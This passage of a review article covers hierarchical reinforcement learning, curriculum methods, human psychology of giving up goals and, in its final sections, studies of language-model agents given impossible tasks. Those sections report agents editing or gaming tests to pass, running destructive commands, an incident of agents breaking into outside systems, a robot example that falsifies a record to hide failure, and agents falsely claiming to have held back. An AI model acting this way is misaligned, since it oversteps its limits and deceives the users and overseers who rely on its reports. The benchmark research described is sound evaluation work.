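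Neither system was clearly better. In Levy and colleagues' comparison, a two-level version of HAC did significantly better than HIRO on three tasks, with the pendulum, the arm and the ant. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (Christen, Jendele and colleagues, 2020) compared them in mazes. In a simple maze, HIRO succeeded 91% of the time and HAC 82%, a difference within the variation between runs. In a complex one, HIRO succeeded 68% of the time and HAC never did. But HIRO was rewarded for getting closer to the destination, whereas HAC learned only from arriving, so the difference may have little to do with how they rewrote their records.

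*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) isolated the effect of rewriting subgoals by comparing several versions in one system, on a U-shaped maze. HIRO's method worked better than HAC's, and both led to faster learning than no rewriting. The comparison used only one maze, though, and Christen and colleagues found all of HAC's techniques useful enough to build into their own system.

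### When rewriting hides the failure

More recently, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, questioned whether the upper policy should use hindsight at all, arguing that it conceals infeasible subgoals. If the policy chooses cell 8 but the robot reaches cell 3, hindsight records cell 3 as the subgoal, and nothing in that record discourages the policy from choosing cell 8 again. The robot may still reach its destination through a series of failed subgoals, but the credit is then spread over so many decisions that the early ones get little.

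One system plans a path of waypoints to each subgoal and records successes and failures differently. Suppose the waypoints to cell 8 are cells 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the robot gets stuck in cell 3. The system makes one record in which choosing cell 8 earned nothing and ended the episode, so the upper policy loses all the reward it could have collected later. It makes another in which choosing cell 2 succeeded, because cell 2 was the last waypoint the robot reached. If the robot had reached cell 8, the system would have made one ordinary record of success. The two records penalize the upper policy for choosing an infeasible subgoal and credit it for the part of the path that worked.

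This is stricter than HAC, since every missed subgoal counts against the upper policy, even when the cause is that the lower policy still performs poorly. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this strictness can make the agent too cautious, so they add a separate exploration policy. It chooses with equal probability among the final goal, the subgoal that currently looks best and a part of the map the robot has seldom visited.

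They are more patient when they assign blame to places. The system makes a stretch of path look longer if the robot often fails there:

```
adjusted length  =  original length × max(1, c × failure rate)
```

They found that a c of 5 worked best. With this value, a corridor where the robot fails on 40% of its runs counts as twice its real length, so the robot takes a detour if one is less than twice as long. If there is no other way, it still uses the corridor. The adjustment begins only after a certain number of successful visits, so that the corridor is not penalized for the lower policy's early incompetence.

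Hwang and colleagues tested the system on nine simulated tasks, with five training runs each. It did better than seven other methods, including HIRO. In the hardest maze, the ant had to collect two keys before going to its destination, and the trained agent did this with only three upper-level decisions. When the researchers used hindsight for the upper policy again, or removed the special failure records, the agent never learned the task. These results support penalising failed subgoals, which HAC already did in its tests. The main comparison did not include HAC, so it does not show whether occasional tests would have been enough.

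Two methods from 2026 try to avoid bad subgoals before the robot attempts them. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a common way of choosing a halfway point:

```
C(g' | s, g)  =  max { d(s, g'),  d(g', g) }
```

In this formula, s is the present situation, g is the goal, g' is a possible subgoal and d is a learned estimate of how hard it is to get from one to another. The best subgoal has the lowest C. Between cell 0 and cell 12, it is cell 6, which is still too far for a lower policy limited to five steps. The method therefore keeps choosing nearer subgoals until the lower policy can reach one, such as cell 3 on the way to cell 6. Training uses stored data instead of new attempts, so if d is wrong about a blocked corridor, there is no chance to discover the error by driving there during training.

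*S3* (2026) instead adds a term to the upper policy's reward, meant to favour subgoals for which the robot's final position is less uncertain. This should make the upper policy's experience more consistent. However, a predictable result can still be a failure, as when a robot sent to cell 8 always stops in cell 3.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

Some agents also choose which goals to practise. They could waste time on goals they have already mastered or on goals they will never reach. A popular way to avoid both is to measure learning progress, which is how much the success rate for a goal has changed recently. As *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) explains, the agent practises most where the change is largest, whether performance is getting better or worse:

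```
LP(g)  =  | success rate for g now  −  success rate for g some time ago |
```

The table shows how the delivery robot might divide its practice time. The robot divides 80% of the time among destinations in proportion to its learning progress on each, and the other 20% equally among all five.

| Destination | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Learning progress | Share of practice |
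|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 3, mastered | 98% | 98% | 0 | 4% |
| Room 5, partly forgotten | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 36% |
| Room 7, improving | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 52% |
| Room 9, reachable only by lift | 0% | 0% | 0 | 4% |
| Room 12, locked | 0% | 0% | 0 | 4% |

Counting losses as well as gains gives the robot a reason to relearn the way to room 5. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) compared both approaches in the video game Minecraft. An agent that counted both gains and losses discovered 82 kinds of item. One that counted only gains discovered 79, but its training was unstable because it repeatedly forgot and rediscovered items.

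An agent that chooses goals by learning progress can stop practising a goal without finding out why its performance has stopped improving. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes such methods as robust because they don't get stuck where progress has levelled off and need no prior knowledge of the environment. Progress is hard to measure when there are very many goals, because the agent cannot keep trying all of them. In *MAGELLAN*, a language-model agent predicts its own learning progress and learns to group related goals. It did about as well as a method that relied on groups defined by experts.

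### Goals that improve only after long effort

The rule treats room 9 and room 12 alike because the robot has made no progress so far on reaching either. The robot could learn to reach room 9 after it has mastered the lift, but no amount of practice will get it into room 12. Every destination gets a small share of practice, which may eventually produce a success in room 9. With thousands of destinations instead of five, that share would be tiny.

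Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020), in *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*, identified this weakness and a second one, which is that an agent may keep practising a nearly mastered task because its scores still vary a little. They proposed practising tasks that are "learnable but not learned yet". The designers put the tasks in order and estimate the lowest and highest average scores for each. The program then calculates how much of a task the agent has mastered:

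```
mastering rate  =  (recent average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)
```

A task counts as learnable to the extent that the agent has mastered every task before it. The robot would rarely practise reaching room 9 until its mastering rate for the lift was close to 1, and would practise it a great deal afterwards, even if it had never reached the room. Willems and colleagues report that this method did significantly better than one based on learning progress on several tasks, including grid puzzles and the addition of nine-digit numbers.

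But the method assumes that somebody knows the right order and that every task is possible. If the designers don't know that room 12 is locked, they will put it after the lift too. Its mastering rate will stay at 0 while the tasks before it are complete, and the method directs practice to tasks in that state. To give slow goals enough time, the method removes the feature of learning progress that would have made the robot give up on a locked room.

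In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) show that practising the goal with the most expected progress is the best choice if three conditions hold. All goals must be equally important, practising one must not immediately change performance on another, and practice must not affect how much the agent can learn later. The lift breaks the last condition, because learning to use it makes later practice on room 9 worthwhile. Even when the conditions hold, past progress predicts future progress imperfectly and gives no basis for ranking goals on which the agent has made none.

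Their solution is to ask a language model before training begins. From descriptions of the goals and the learner, it judges which goals would help with which others, and which abilities would indicate that the agent is ready to practise a given goal. The second judgment gives each goal m a feasibility score:

```
f(m)  =  E(from scratch, m)  +  Σ_s E(s, m) · P(s)
```

P(s) is the agent's current success rate on another goal s, and E(s, m) is the weight that the language model gives to s as a sign of readiness for m. The weights for each m add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.7 to using the lift and 0.3 to reaching room 8 as signs that the robot is ready for room 9. If the robot succeeds at using the lift 80% of the time and at reaching room 8 50% of the time, room 9 gets a score of 0.71, even though the robot has never reached it.

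Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, a simulated world where an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. In one set of experiments, the agent's target was one difficult goal, but it could also practise the others. The table gives average success rates over five runs, after about 1.5 billion steps.

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's judgments |
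|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended with similar success, but the new one learned faster. Agents that practised only the target ended with no success on any of the four. For the wood target, the new method had the agent practise collecting smaller amounts while its success with 64 pieces was still zero, and shifted practice to 64 as the agent became reliable at the smaller amounts.

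The comparison put the learning-progress method at a disadvantage, however. Because only the target counted, that method ignored progress on the other 255 goals and divided the rest of its practice evenly among them. When all 256 goals counted equally, the two methods had similar results for an ordinary learner. For a learner that could reuse its behaviour for one goal while pursuing another, the language model's judgments raised the average success rate from 25.5% to 31.3%.

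Most of the benefit came from information about which goals would help with others. The feasibility score often made learning start earlier, but it delayed progress on the furnace and did not consistently improve the final results. It also cannot identify an infeasible goal, because failing at a goal does not affect that goal's score. If the language model has no information that room 12 is locked, the score for delivering there will rise as the robot gets better at using the lift, however many deliveries fail. Pappalardo and colleagues limit the damage by giving only a tenth of all practice to goals chosen by this score, but attempts to reach the locked room could still use part of that tenth until training ends.

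## How do people separate a bad choice from a bad attempt, and when do they give up?

Learners such as HAC divide the blame for a failure using rules their designers chose. People face the same problem without such rules. A tennis player who loses a point may have chosen the wrong shot or hit the right one badly. Psychologists can study how people tell the two apart by giving everyone the same rewards and varying only the apparent cause of the failures.

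### Choosing by key press and choosing by reaching

In *Credit assignment in movement-dependent reinforcement learning* (McDougle, Boggess and colleagues, 2016), 60 people made 600 choices between two targets to earn points, which they could exchange for money. On each trial, the chosen target gave either points (a hit) or nothing (a miss). The safer target gave points more often, but fewer each time. For example, a target that gave 10 points 90% of the time might be paired with one that gave 90 points 10% of the time. Both targets always had the same average payoff, 9 points in this example, and they swapped roles several times.

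| Group (20 people each) | Signs of a miss | What the researchers told them | Target they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a key | Colour change and a buzz | You have no control over misses | Safer |
| Reached, with a cursor | The same, and a cursor outside the target | You miss when your reach is inaccurate | Riskier |
| Reached, without a cursor | Colour change and a buzz | You miss when your reach is inaccurate | Neither |

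In fact, the researchers had fixed the same sequence of hits and misses for everyone in advance. If an accurate reach was due to be a miss, the computer showed the cursor slightly to one side of the target. The participants could not see their hands, and in questionnaires afterwards they showed no awareness of the trick. After a false miss, they corrected their aim away from the side where the cursor had appeared.

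Both targets had the same average payoff, so neither preference was a mistake. The result shows that people respond differently to a missing reward when their own movement seems to be at fault, but it doesn't show whether this helps them.

### How an execution error changes the value of an option

McDougle and colleagues explained the reversal with a model in which people keep an estimate V of what each target x is worth and update it after every choice:

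```
δ  =  r − V(x)
after a hit:    V(x)  ←  V(x) + α_hit δ
after a miss:   V(x)  ←  V(x) + α_miss δ
```

Here r is the number of points received and δ is the reward prediction error, the actual reward minus the expected reward. The learning rates α_hit and α_miss, between 0 and 1, set how far the estimate moves. If a person attributes a miss to their own movement, α_miss is low and the target keeps most of its value.

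Suppose somebody values a target at 40 points and then misses, so that δ is −40. The value falls to 20 if α_miss is 0.5, but only to 36 if α_miss is 0.1. If they value the other target at 30, one miss is enough to make it look better when α_miss is 0.5, but it takes three misses in a row when α_miss is 0.1.

The same reduction can produce a preference for risk. The next table shows the values the estimates would settle around if someone chose each of the two example targets many times.

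| Learning rate after a miss | Safer target (10 points, 90% hits) | Riskier target (90 points, 10% hits) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the rate after a hit | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Equal to the rate after a hit | 9 | 9 |
| A quarter of the rate after a hit | 9.7 | 27.7 |
| Zero | 10 | 90 |

When McDougle and colleagues fitted the model to people's choices, the learning rate in the key-press group was much higher after a miss than after a hit. In the group that saw a cursor, the learning rate after a miss was low. In the last row of the table, a person who ignored execution errors altogether would value the riskier target at 90 points, although it earns an average of 9. That would be reasonable only if they could expect to stop missing.

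A rival model tracks the size of the payoff and the chance of a hit separately, then multiplies them. It fitted the choices of the key-press group and the group without a cursor better than the model with two learning rates did, but fitted the cursor group worse. People may therefore sometimes estimate their own accuracy separately instead of discounting the failure.

### Movement errors or a sense of control?

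An automatic signal may explain the reduced update. When a cursor appears somewhere other than where the person expected, the brain registers a sensory prediction error, which it uses to correct later movements. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, plays a large part in this. People may instead be reasoning from a belief about whether they control the outcome.

Two more experiments by McDougle and colleagues seemed to support the automatic signal. In the first, with four groups of 10, the researchers told some people who reached that they couldn't control their misses, and told some who pressed keys that they could. These instructions made no difference to people's preferences. In the second, 10 people with a degenerating cerebellum preferred the safer target whether they pressed keys or reached, while 10 healthy people of similar age showed the same reversal as in the original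 experiment. The patients differed significantly from the healthy group when both groups saw a cursor, but a test of whether the overall pattern differed between them was inconclusive.

The same research group then tested the two explanations more directly in *Credit assignment in a motor decision making task is influenced by agency* (Parvin, McDougle and colleagues, 2018). Sixty people reached for targets, and 20 of them saw the cursor only after a two-second delay. Such a delay greatly weakens the sensory signal, so it should have made them more sensitive to misses. They chose the riskier target somewhat less often than people who saw the cursor at once, though they still preferred it. But a third group, which saw the cursor at once and then waited two extra seconds before the next trial, showed a similar reduction. The longer gap between choices is therefore a simpler explanation than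 the weaker signal.

The second experiment had 80 participants, none of whom saw where their reaches ended. The researchers told half of them that misses depended on the accuracy of their reach, and the other half that misses depended on the target. Half of each group also saw a cursor after every miss, always midway between the two targets. Those who saw the cursor knew it was irrelevant, but their reaches still gradually drifted away from it. The cursor did not affect which target they chose, but the instructions did. Participants told that misses depended on the target preferred the safer one, while those told that misses depended on their reach had no consistent preference.

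Parvin and colleagues suggest that people treat their movement errors as random, so a recent miss does little to help them predict the next reach, but that they expect a miss to recur if they attribute it to the target. They also suggest that instructions had no effect in the earlier study because the cursor still appeared close to the chosen target, which may have left people feeling in control whatever the researchers told them.

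The later study gives good evidence that beliefs about control matter, and it weakens the case for an automatic signal.

### Weaker prediction errors in the brain

If people give less weight to a missed reach than to an accurate reach that earns nothing, the difference might be visible in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward. In *Neural Signatures of Prediction Errors in a Decision-Making Task*, McDougle, Butcher and colleagues (2019) had people in a brain scanner choose among three slot machines by making short reaches. Each machine paid 10 cents on 40% of trials. On the other trials, either the cursor landed outside the machine or the reach was accurate but earned nothing, and the machines differed in how often each happened.

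People switched machines more often after they reached accurately but got no reward than after they missed, although both outcomes earned nothing. They were no more likely to switch after a miss than after a reward. However, their overall preference for the machine with the most misses was weak and not statistically significant.

Activity in the striatum followed the model's prediction errors on rewarded trials and on accurate reaches that went unrewarded, but not reliably after a miss. This fits the reduced update, but the imaging analysis covered only about 20 people. Some may also have suspected that the researchers were altering the cursor, since on average they rated their control over it near the middle of the scale. McDougle and colleagues found no sign that false feedback changed the striatum's response to rewards, but they had too few trials to check this for failures.

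They also did not test failures with an external cause, such as somebody knocking the participant's hand away. A learner that looked for the real cause should discount those failures as well.

In all these experiments, people changed only which target or machine they chose. Their final goal, earning a reward, stayed the same. Every option gave a reward some of the time, so nobody had to recognise an infeasible goal or decide when to stop trying altogether.

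### Staying with the goal that is furthest along

The decision is harder when a goal takes many steps, because a person may have made a lot of progress toward a goal that has since become difficult. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, studied this with a card game. Players collected cat, hat or car tokens and earned 10 points for each set of seven identical tokens. In each round, they chose which kind to try for. In some blocks of 30 rounds, one kind arrived on 80% of tries and the others on 20%. A different kind became the easy one when the next block began. Players knew when this change happened, but had to discover which kind was now easy.

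Players kept their tokens when they switched sets, but they still tended to choose the set with the most tokens over the one that was easiest to collect.

Choosing the set with the most tokens can be sensible when that set is almost complete, so Aenugu and O'Doherty compared the players with a program that estimated which set would bring a reward soonest. On about 40% of rounds, the program would not have chosen the set with the most tokens, but people still chose that set more often than the program's choice. They completed fewer sets than the program, and the gap was largest in the blocks where one token was much easier to get. Telling people the probabilities, but not which token was easy, reduced the bias without removing it.

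Players also tended to come back to an advanced set after leaving it. A mere dislike of switching would not explain this. Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum:

```
momentum  =  progress so far × current rate of progress
```

By contrast, the rational stopping rule depends only on what another try can still achieve, so past progress matters only if it reduces the remaining work. The two ways of choosing often agree, as these examples show. Tokens for the old set, which the player had been collecting, now arrive on 20% of tries, and tokens for the new set arrive on 80%.

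| Tokens in old set | Tokens in new set | Momentum, old and new | Average tries to finish, old and new | Higher momentum | Faster to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0.14 and 0.23 | 10 and 6.3 | New | New |
| 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0.17 and 0 | 5 and 8.8 | Old | Old |
| 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0.11 and 0 | 15 and 8.8 | Old | New |

Momentum gives a poor answer in the last row because a set without any tokens has no momentum, however easy it would be to complete. The full model reduces this problem by adding a separate term b for each goal, which can give it value before there is any progress:

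```
Q  =  v m + b
δ  =  γ Q(next) − Q(now)
v  ←  v + α δ m
b  ←  b + α δ
```

Q is the goal's value, m is the fraction completed, v is the learned rate of progress, and γ reduces the value of later results. Suppose a set has five of its seven tokens and a value of 0.50, with b = 0, γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 0.5. A round without a token lowers the value only to 0.46, because the five tokens are still there. Repeated failures therefore reduce momentum slowly. In the model of the two targets, a miss with the same learning rate would have halved the value.

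Aenugu and O'Doherty report that their model explained people's choices better than the alternatives they tried. In their simulations, when a token arrived on 60% of tries and γ was below 0.9, the value could fall as a set neared completion. This drop might draw an agent away just before it finished.

The game provides controlled evidence that accumulated progress can keep people on a slower course. But players could still complete every set and could return later to one they had left, so giving up an unattainable goal may be harder than leaving a set was.

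### An unattainable goal on an exercise bicycle

Ntoumanis, Healy and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals*, gave 66 athletes an unattainable goal in the laboratory. Each athlete first cycled as far as possible in two minutes. The researchers then set a goal for an eight-minute ride at 95% of four times that distance. During the longer ride, a computer falsified the distance display to make the goal appear out of reach. No athlete reported suspecting this.

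Before the ride, the athletes rated their autonomous reasons for pursuing the goal, such as enjoyment or personal importance, and their controlled reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment or meeting expectations. Afterwards, they rated how easily they had stopped thinking about the goal and turned to other goals.

Athletes with stronger autonomous motives found it harder to let go of the goal mentally, but easier to take up another one. The analysis explained 18% of the variation in letting go and 16% in taking up another goal, and autonomous motives accounted for most of this. Controlled motives did not reliably predict either response. The athletes failed under controlled conditions, but the researchers measured their motives instead of assigning them, so some other difference between the athletes could explain the results. The athletes also reported their own responses, and the researchers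 did not record how long anyone kept trying.

In a second study, athletes could switch to another task that served the same higher goal. Those with more autonomous motives again found it harder to let go of the first goal mentally. They also found it easier to take up the alternative, especially if they realised early that the first goal was unattainable. Ntoumanis and colleagues suggest that when people realise this late, continued brooding may make it hard to let go even after they have taken up another goal.

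### Stopping without letting go

An athlete can stop cycling and go on thinking about the missed distance. In *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on giving up goals, Kappes and Schattke (2022) separate three parts of disengagement that need not happen together:

- Behavioural disengagement means no longer putting effort into the goal.
- Cognitive disengagement means no longer being occupied with it in thought.
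- Affective disengagement means no longer being emotionally committed to it.

An experiment that measures only how long people work on an unsolvable puzzle shows when they stop trying (behavioural disengagement), but they may still want to solve it. After a deadline has passed, people can't put in more effort, so their lack of effort is weak evidence that they have given up the goal.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced many goals of this kind. In one survey the review describes, over a quarter of participants had stopped pursuing a goal or were unsure whether they would continue, yet participants still cared about their goals. Hubley and Scholer called goals "frozen" when people had stopped putting in effort but were still committed to them. People with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, depression and anxiety. The self-reports show only an association, so distress may also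 have made it harder for people to let go of their goals.

Mayer and Freund compared setting a goal aside with giving it up. In their experiment, people had two goals that competed for time and withdrew effort from one of them, either temporarily or permanently. Both groups felt less conflict, but those who could return to the goal felt less regret, and the value they placed on it fell less on average than in the group that had to give it up. Setting a goal aside can still turn into giving it up. Some people who could have returned to the goal did not, and the value they placed on it fell about as much as if they had been told to give it up permanently.

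In Eric Klinger's theory of how people give up goals, they first respond to an obstacle by trying harder and wanting the goal more. If they keep failing, they become angry, then sad, and finally recover and commit to new goals. Other researchers describe an "action crisis", in which people go back and forth between planning how to reach a goal and questioning whether to pursue it. Kappes and Schattke say that there is still little research on how people give up goals over time, and that some may let go suddenly while others waver for a long time.

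A planning agent in the GOAL language can remove a goal completely by deleting it from its list. For people, withdrawing effort may be only the first step in giving up a goal. Someone who has stopped trying but still wants the result has changed their behaviour, but may have barely revised the goal.

### Athletes who fell short during a season

People can also lower a goal instead of giving up on it. In *Missing the mark*, Donovan and Williams (2003) followed 100 college track and field athletes through an eight-week season. The athletes had goals for their next competition and for the whole season, and they were more likely to lower both after missing a goal by a large margin.

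The relation between the size of the shortfall and goal revision also depended on whether the athletes thought the cause was stable, meaning likely to last, and on how much of the season remained. A runner who blames a slow race on a strong headwind can reasonably expect a better result next week with the same goal, but if the cause is a lasting injury, the shortfall is much better evidence that the goal is too high. This field study of real competitions shows how athletes revised goals that mattered to them, but the researchers did not control what caused the poor results or what the athletes believed about the causes.

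Researchers can change such beliefs by giving people feedback about why they failed. Rascle (2015), in *Durability and Generalization of Attribution-Based Feedback Following Failure*, found that this feedback affected people's expectations of success and their persistence up to four weeks later, even on a different task, throwing darts. Earlier studies had found that athletes benefited from learning to attribute failure to temporary causes they could control. Such feedback helps when the attempt was at fault, but people who believe this feedback when the goal is infeasible may waste more effort on it.

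## What do language-model agents do when a task cannot be done?

In a language-model agent, a language model reads an instruction, calls tools such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Like the athletes on the exercise bicycles, the agent usually pursues a goal set by somebody else, who is often not watching. When the goal is infeasible, the agent has to decide whether to stop and what to tell its user. Researchers study these decisions by giving agents tasks designed to be impossible.

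### Five responses to an impossible task

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and somebody has locked room 12 for good. The robot could respond in at least five ways:

- Keep trying the door, or look for other ways in.
- Stop and report that it cannot get into the room.
- Ask the clerk for help or for a different destination.
- Tell the clerk, falsely, that it has delivered the parcel.
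- Replace the task with an easier one, for example by changing the entry in the building's computer from "undelivered" to "delivered".

Replacing the task is a kind of goal revision. The clerk wanted the parcel in room 12 and used the computer's record only to check that it had arrived. A robot that edits the record to show "delivered" has replaced the clerk's goal, which it cannot achieve, with the easier goal of changing the record. The clerk has not agreed to this and may never find out, because the clerk would check the edited record. If the robot left the parcel at the front desk and told the clerk, it would also have changed the goal, but the clerk could object.

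A false report is easier to catch than an altered record because it leaves the "undelivered" entry in place. Altering the record destroys the evidence that something went wrong, so nobody will investigate and find out about the locked door.

An agent's behaviour doesn't show whether its internal goal has changed. The robot may have treated the record as the real goal from the start. Either way, it is pursuing something the clerk did not authorise.

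### Tasks with a missing tool

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by removing tools. They ran three models on 2,327 solvable tasks from four existing collections and noted which tools appeared in every successful run. Those tools were probably indispensable, so they removed them, which produced 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible. Two people checked 283 of these and confirmed that 94.7% were. In most of the others, another tool could do the same job or the request already contained the missing information.

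The instructions told each agent to judge first whether its tools were sufficient. If they weren't, it had to answer "STOP" and name what was missing, without filling the gap from memory or trying a workaround. All nine models often carried on anyway. The table shows averages over the four collections for five of the models.

| Model | Solvable tasks completed | Infeasible tasks on which it carried on |
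|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at stopping, but it completed fewer solvable tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It may have been less capable at these tasks or stopped when it should have continued. We can't tell which from the success rates, because an unnecessary stop lowers them just as any other failure does.

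The rates also depended heavily on the type of task. In simulated customer service for shops and airlines, which takes many steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept going in 99.1% of the infeasible cases and GPT-5.5 in 35.5%.

Cheng and colleagues checked by hand 100 runs in which the agent carried on instead of stopping. In 91 of them, the agent had given a final answer without using any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorised answers from the public collections. Still, an agent that failed to stop used, on average, between 2.3 and 5 times as much text as one that stopped early.

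### Puzzles with no solution

An agent can have all its tools and still face a goal that no sequence of actions reaches. Classical planners can sometimes prove that a goal is unreachable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested whether language models recognise when this is so. It used 50 planning tasks written in ordinary English, each with a hidden formal model that let a program check every action. Ten tasks had no solution, including a delivery puzzle in which the only truck in the destination city had been removed. The language model either wrote a complete plan or acted step by step, and in both cases it could declare the task unsolvable.

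The agents declared the task unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, or 8.9%. Thirteen of those declarations came from a single puzzle in which a robot could never pick anything up. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the agents wrongly declared the task unsolvable once. So they were right 32 of the 33 times they called a task unsolvable, but when they didn't, that was almost no evidence that a solution existed.

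These rates don't describe current agents because the models are too old. They belong to the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, from 2024 and early 2025, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without extended reasoning. GPT-5.5's better results in the missing-tool experiment may partly reflect progress, but the tasks also differ. An agent can spot a missing payment tool by reading its list of tools, but recognising an unsolvable puzzle may require ruling out many possible plans.

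### Impossible requests on a desktop computer

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave agents control of a simulated desktop computer. Thirty of the 90 tasks were contradictory or infeasible. One was to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them. Another was to set aside 20,000 gigabytes of a 54-gigabyte disk as extra memory.

A language model then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had pursued the goal blindly and whether it had carried out the undesired action. On a sample of 48 runs from all 90 tasks, it agreed with human judges 93.75% of the time. It found blind pursuit in an average of 87.4% of the contradictory or infeasible tasks across nine models. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 70%, while GPT-5's was 96.6%. Agents carried out the undesired action in only 28.9% of cases, partly because nearly half of these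 tasks could not be completed.

An agent that keeps trying an impossible task can do more harm than producing useless text. When the ordinary disk program failed to create the oversized area, some agents switched to powerful system commands, which sometimes left the simulated computer unable to start. The delivery robot would make the same mistake if it rammed a locked door.

Some agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the disk was far too small, then reasoned that it should proceed because the user had asked. Better detection of infeasible goals would not have prevented this, since the agent had already detected the problem and wrongly decided to proceed.

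The rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced blind pursuit. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Changing the test instead of solving the problem

Programmers often judge software with tests, which run a piece of code and compare its results with the expected ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives coding agents existing programming tasks with the tests changed to contradict the written description of what the code should do, so that no code can satisfy both. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime.

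The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them. If a test contradicted the description, they were to stop and explain the problem. Any agent that passed must therefore have violated the description, the ban on editing or both. Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks that agents passed the "cheating rate".

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from large software projects when one expected result in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted one another. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong result, it cheated on only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that passed them but did not match the description. These agents also replaced the task, because they were trying to make the tests pass instead of making the program work.

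Favouring the tests over the description counts as unauthorised only because the instructions gave priority to the description. In a looser version of the instructions, Zhong and colleagues told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. No agent can do both, so one that favours the tests may have resolved the conflict badly, but it hasn't clearly exceeded its instructions.

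Even under strict instructions, it can be hard to tell whether a model has replaced the task or misunderstood it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a program from using outdated settings. It instead wrote code that preferred them, as the altered test required, and described this as keeping the program compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not determine whether the model had invented an excuse or misread the task.

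### Newer models on the same kind of task

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reused seven of the software tasks with newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The study followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents kept looking for other routes after the ordinary ways of doing their task had failed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the plain version of the experiment, the agents learned that the tests were contradictory but were told nothing about what others had done or allowed. None edited a protected test in 46 valid runs.

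The models differed in how often they told a human about the problem. When the instructions did not specify how to end the task, Claude Fable 5.1 referred the problem to a human in all 13 runs, Gemini in 4 of 8, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 12. When the instructions said to stop on finding a flawed test, no model referred the problem to a human in any of 13 runs. The user's tests were equally safe, but an agent that only stops may leave its user to work out why it stopped.

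This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the cheating measured in 2025 has disappeared. The prompt revealed the contradiction, so the agents did not have to discover it. Zhang counted only edits to the tests, while *ImpossibleBench* counted every way of passing them. There were also few runs, especially for Gemini, which had ten. A model that edits the tests in one run out of ten, on average, would still have a 35% chance of making no such edits in ten independent runs.

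### An agent that always quits

If researchers measured only how often agents persist with impossible tasks, an agent that refused every task would get the best score, even though it would complete none of the tasks that can be done.

Adding solvable tasks helps, but it may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues also report a combined score, which gives a point for stopping on an infeasible task or completing a solvable one. Their customer service set had 107 infeasible tasks and 165 solvable ones. The tasks were so hard that an agent that always stopped would have scored 39% (107 out of 272), higher than any of the nine models tested. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 37%.

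*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by pairing every solvable task with a version that differs in one respect, such as a missing tool or an added contradiction. An agent earns credit only if it acts on the solvable version and holds back on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random can expect at most 25%. Some of the 263 pairs involve ambiguous or dangerous requests instead of infeasible ones.

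Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was practically level with 59.4%. They got there differently:

| | Acted when it should | Held back when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% |

Claude would have come out well ahead if the test had contained only impossible tasks, and Gemini if it had contained only solvable ones. The first column shows only whether the agent took the required action, not how well it did the whole task.

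Agents got both versions right in 67% of pairs with a missing tool, but in 33% of pairs with contradictory instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.7% when a tool was missing. The difference between the two obstacles fits the earlier comparison between reading a list of tools and searching for a plan, since an obstacle is easier to recognise when the agent can see it directly.

Liu and colleagues also sorted what the agents did when they should have held back:

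| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without clearly refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| Went ahead and did not refuse | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

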